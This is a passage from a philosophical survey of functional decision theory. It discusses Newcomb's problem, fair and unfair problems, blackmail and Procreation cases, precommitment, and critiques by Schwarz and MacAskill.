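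- EDT condemns taking one box. Taking one box is then a nearly certain sign of the million, so EDT recommends it.
- EDT condemns taking both. Taking both is then a nearly certain sign of the million, so EDT recommends that.
- EDT condemns neither. The predictor then never leaves the million, so taking both is better by $1,000, and EDT condemns taking one.

Each possibility is self-contradictory, so nobody can carry out the announced plan. A predictor can reward choices that are irrational according to EDT only if the reward is a surprise, and the rewards in Newcomb's problem are not a surprise. Lewis calls the result "a standoff" because he can go on thinking that the other side's riches prove nothing while they continue to disagree.

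The same reasoning protects an FDT agent who knows that the prediction depends on her procedure's output. It doesn't protect EDT agents who can see into both boxes. They take both, so an accurate predictor will usually have left them poor, and they need Lewis's excuse too.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a bad theory can do well in a particular problem. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards them for it. Those rewards would not support the theory, because it does badly almost everywhere else. But they argue that Lewis can't dismiss the million that one-boxers get in Newcomb's problem as a reward for irrationality, since whether one-boxing is irrational is the question in dispute. *Richness and rationality* defends Lewis's view that the argument from riches doesn't settle the debate over CDT.

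### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares informally define a fair problem to distinguish Newcomb's problem from one that rewards agents for using alphabetical decision theory. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. The outcome may depend on predictions of that behavior, but not on how she arrives at it. A problem in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT is therefore unfair, while Newcomb's problem is fair because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory, though they have no formal definition of fairness.

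The twin prisoner's dilemma seems fair by this standard, because anyone who would cooperate with her copy gets $1,000,000, whatever her reasons. A game against FairBot doesn't quite meet the standard, because two agents who are equally sure to cooperate can get different payoffs if FairBot can prove this about only one of them.

A footnote by Yudkowsky and Soares describes a harder case. Someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anybody who makes the same choice as the copy. Fiona is always punished, while Carl, a CDT agent, may escape. The game looks fair because the punishment depends only on what each agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unfair to Fiona and would compare her result with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. They don't know a general way to convert problems like this.

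The twin prisoner's dilemma already works this way, because each agent plays against her own copy, so treating both games alike is consistent. But critics can point out that matching problems this way always gives Fiona and Carl different opponents, which is what the critics objected to.

Schwarz asks what "depends" means in the definition of a fair problem. If it means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He concludes that FDT does better only if "depends" is interpreted in a way chosen to favor it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill adds that each theory's recommendation has the highest expected utility according to that theory, so expected utility can't decide between them.

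Defenders can reply that they mean average winnings, which anyone can count without choosing a theory, but they still have to say whose winnings to average. MacAskill found several answers in the 2017 paper, including what followers of a theory earn in general, what they would earn if they faced a problem repeatedly, and what an agent would earn in situations other than her own.

### Cases in which FDT agents do worse

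A blackmail problem shows how much the choice of average matters. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, which would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent can stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts the agent will pay. Suppose she always blackmails agents who would pay, and mistakenly blackmails 0.09% of those who would refuse.

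| | Average loss of all agents | Loss of those she blackmails |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agents, who refuse | $900 | $1,000,000 |
| CDT agents, who pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |

FDT agents refuse to pay as long as the blackmailer's error rate is below 0.1%. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so they would pay.

Schwarz thinks the second column shows an obvious sense in which CDT agents do better: among agents who face the choice between paying and refusing, those who follow CDT lose far less. He accepts that it also makes sense to count how rarely FDT agents face blackmail, as an engineer would when building an agent to do well over its lifetime. But an engineer who expected someone to punish FDT agents would not build one.

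A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, the case where an FDT agent loses can't occur, and that if she does, the case is rare. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers to ask which theory gets better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, but admits he can't prove this is the better test.

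He also offers a case called Procreation, in which an FDT agent must decide whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable, though she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended having no children, she would probably not exist. So she has children, and her life is much worse than that of a CDT agent who declines.

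The result again depends on whom we replace. If we replace only the daughter with a CDT agent, she exists because her father followed FDT, and she avoids the misery he accepted. If we replace the father too, he has no children, so she is never born. This case is harder for FDT than the twin game because it isn't clear how to count a person who doesn't exist when calculating average welfare. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

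A June 2026 blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, adds two more challenges. In the first, a predictor gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing to anyone who would take one. Yudkowsky and Soares call such cases unfair because they reward an agent for her behavior in a different problem. The post argues in reply that Newcomb's problem also makes the payout depend on a choice in a decision problem.

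There is still a difference, because in Newcomb's problem the agent can respond to the reward. An FDT agent who knew about the second predictor would include his million in her calculation. If both predictors were 99% accurate, taking one box would be worth $990,000 + $10,000 = $1,000,000 and taking both would be worth $11,000 + $990,000 = $1,001,000, so she would take both. The second predictor makes FDT agents poorer only if they don't know about him when they choose.

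The post's second challenge is that EDT agents do best in the smoking lesion problem, because they are less likely to smoke and so tend to be healthier. But following EDT doesn't protect anyone from the lesion. If people got their decision theories at random, EDT agents would have the lesion as often as everyone else, and would also miss out on the pleasure of smoking.

### Precommitment and self-modification

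CDT agents would often choose to behave as FDT agents do if they could choose early enough. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that someone will copy her on Tuesday, and that she will then play the prisoner's dilemma against her copy. On Monday, she would pay up to $999,000 to commit herself, and therefore her future copy, to cooperating. If she could first commit herself on Wednesday, after the copying, she would refuse.

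The pattern is the same if she can rewrite her whole decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that under CDT she should stop using CDT in future problems but keep using it in any already under way. If she rewrote herself on Monday, she would cooperate with a copy made on Tuesday and defect against one made on Sunday. She would do this even if the Sunday copy had rewritten itself in the same way and was just as similar to her, and the payoffs were the same.

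Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory to recommend its own use, so they count this against CDT. They also point out that commitments take foresight and can be expensive, and that FDT agents don't need them. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. On their view, the agent reasons correctly on both days, because on Monday she can still influence what her copy will do and on Wednesday she can't.

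EDT agents also want to restrict their future selves. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an EDT agent who expected to face the two transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the million would lead her to take both boxes. FDT agents have no reason to buy one.

But it is hard to judge a theory by whether it recommends its own use. MacAskill says that in a world where people burned FDT agents at the stake, he would hope his child followed any other theory. An FDT agent in that world would have the same reason to switch theories, if she could do so before anyone found out. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, so far as they know, FDT recommends itself in fair problems.

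It is also unclear why FDT agents should get credit for something that CDT agents could do by other means. A reader of the 2026 post raised this objection about a case in which an employer won't hire anyone who would steal. If the CDT agent can "decide to follow FDT" before the employer judges her, that decision binds her not to steal, but she could bind herself equally well in another way. The objection is weaker for copies who learn of the game only after being copied, because CDT then gives them no reason to bind themselves.

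We can picture the disagreement as an experiment in which an experimenter assigns decision theories at random. If she assigns them before the copying, FDT agents earn $999,000 more than CDT agents. If she assigns a theory to only one player after the copying, that player no longer shares the opponent's procedure, so an FDT agent who knew this would defect and earn the same as a CDT agent.

CDT agents don't win either experiment, so someone choosing a procedure for agents that others may copy has a good reason to avoid CDT. But neither experiment shows which act is rational for an agent who already has a procedure and a copy.

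### Good dispositions and rational acts

MacAskill thinks the argument from performance confuses a standard for judging acts with a method for choosing them. In chess, checkmate is the standard for winning, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts. He thinks the most profitable method would not be CDT, EDT or FDT, because no brain could carry out their calculations at every moment, and which rules of thumb work best depends on the world.

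His proposal to use CDT to judge characters as well as acts also covers the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is then the right act, but it may still be right for a player to have a cooperative character, for example if other people can tell that she has it or if she will play again. In a single game against an exact copy, a cooperative character benefits her only if she had it before the copy was made.

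Defenders of FDT need a principle that lets them infer which act is rational from which procedure is best. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that if it is rational to commit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had committed to it. Gauthier's defense of constrained maximizers relied on a similar principle. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) was Parfit's second attempt to refute Gauthier's claim that acting rationally requires acting morally, even when this is worse for the agent.

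The principle also has defenders outside the debate about FDT. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, that is, can stick to a plan even when it conflicts with her present preferences. Some defenders of resoluteness argue that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. Others first evaluate ways of deliberating, rather than acts, and then argue that it is rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating.

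Schwarz's suggestion to give CDT agents different preferences doesn't need such a principle, and it also works against blackmail. An agent so proud that she would rather be ruined than submit would refuse to pay, and blackmailers who knew this would leave her alone.

The 2026 post agrees with MacAskill. It grants that it is better to be someone who refuses blackmail, but argues that paying is rational once the threat has arrived. An earlier post, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, says nobody disputes that people who take one box are better off on average, but argues that decision theory is about what is rational, which is a different question.

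To support this distinction, the 2026 post describes a world in which everyone has fallen into a deep sleep. A 99.9% accurate predictor wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. An FDT agent who values being awake enough will cut off her leg. The post argues that this is crazy, since by then she has already been awake for thirty years.

This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that there is no driver to whom the agent might owe something. A defender of FDT can explain why the case feels worse by saying that losing a leg is much worse than losing $1,000, but the defender still has to accept that the sleeper should give up the leg.

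Some defenders reply to such cases that the agent can't be sure she is the real person rather than the predictor's simulation. The post answers that she may know that she is conscious and the simulation isn't, and that a selfish simulation wouldn't care what happened to the real person. The first answer creates a problem for the post's own example, because if the agent can tell that she isn't the simulation, she has information that it lacks, and its choice may be a poor guide to hers. The second answer is stronger, and it applies equally to selfish twins such as Dorothea and Theodora.

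The post's other main objection is that FDT has no content until someone explains how changing one algorithm's output would change another's. If so, nobody can get higher payoffs by following it. A footnote makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated, so the objection doesn't apply to the game between exact copies. A commenter who accepts FDT thought critics should at least acknowledge its important ideas, and suggested that the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation could determine whether two systems run the same algorithm.

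In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposed a compromise in which the puzzling recommendations come from a separate consideration, something like "cooperating with your past self", instead of from a theory of rational choice. A causal decision theorist could then agree that the traveller has a reason to pay the driver without changing her view of which act is rational. One reader objected that this gives up the word "rational" too soon. Until a more elegant account of rationality had been ruled out, the reader didn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational.
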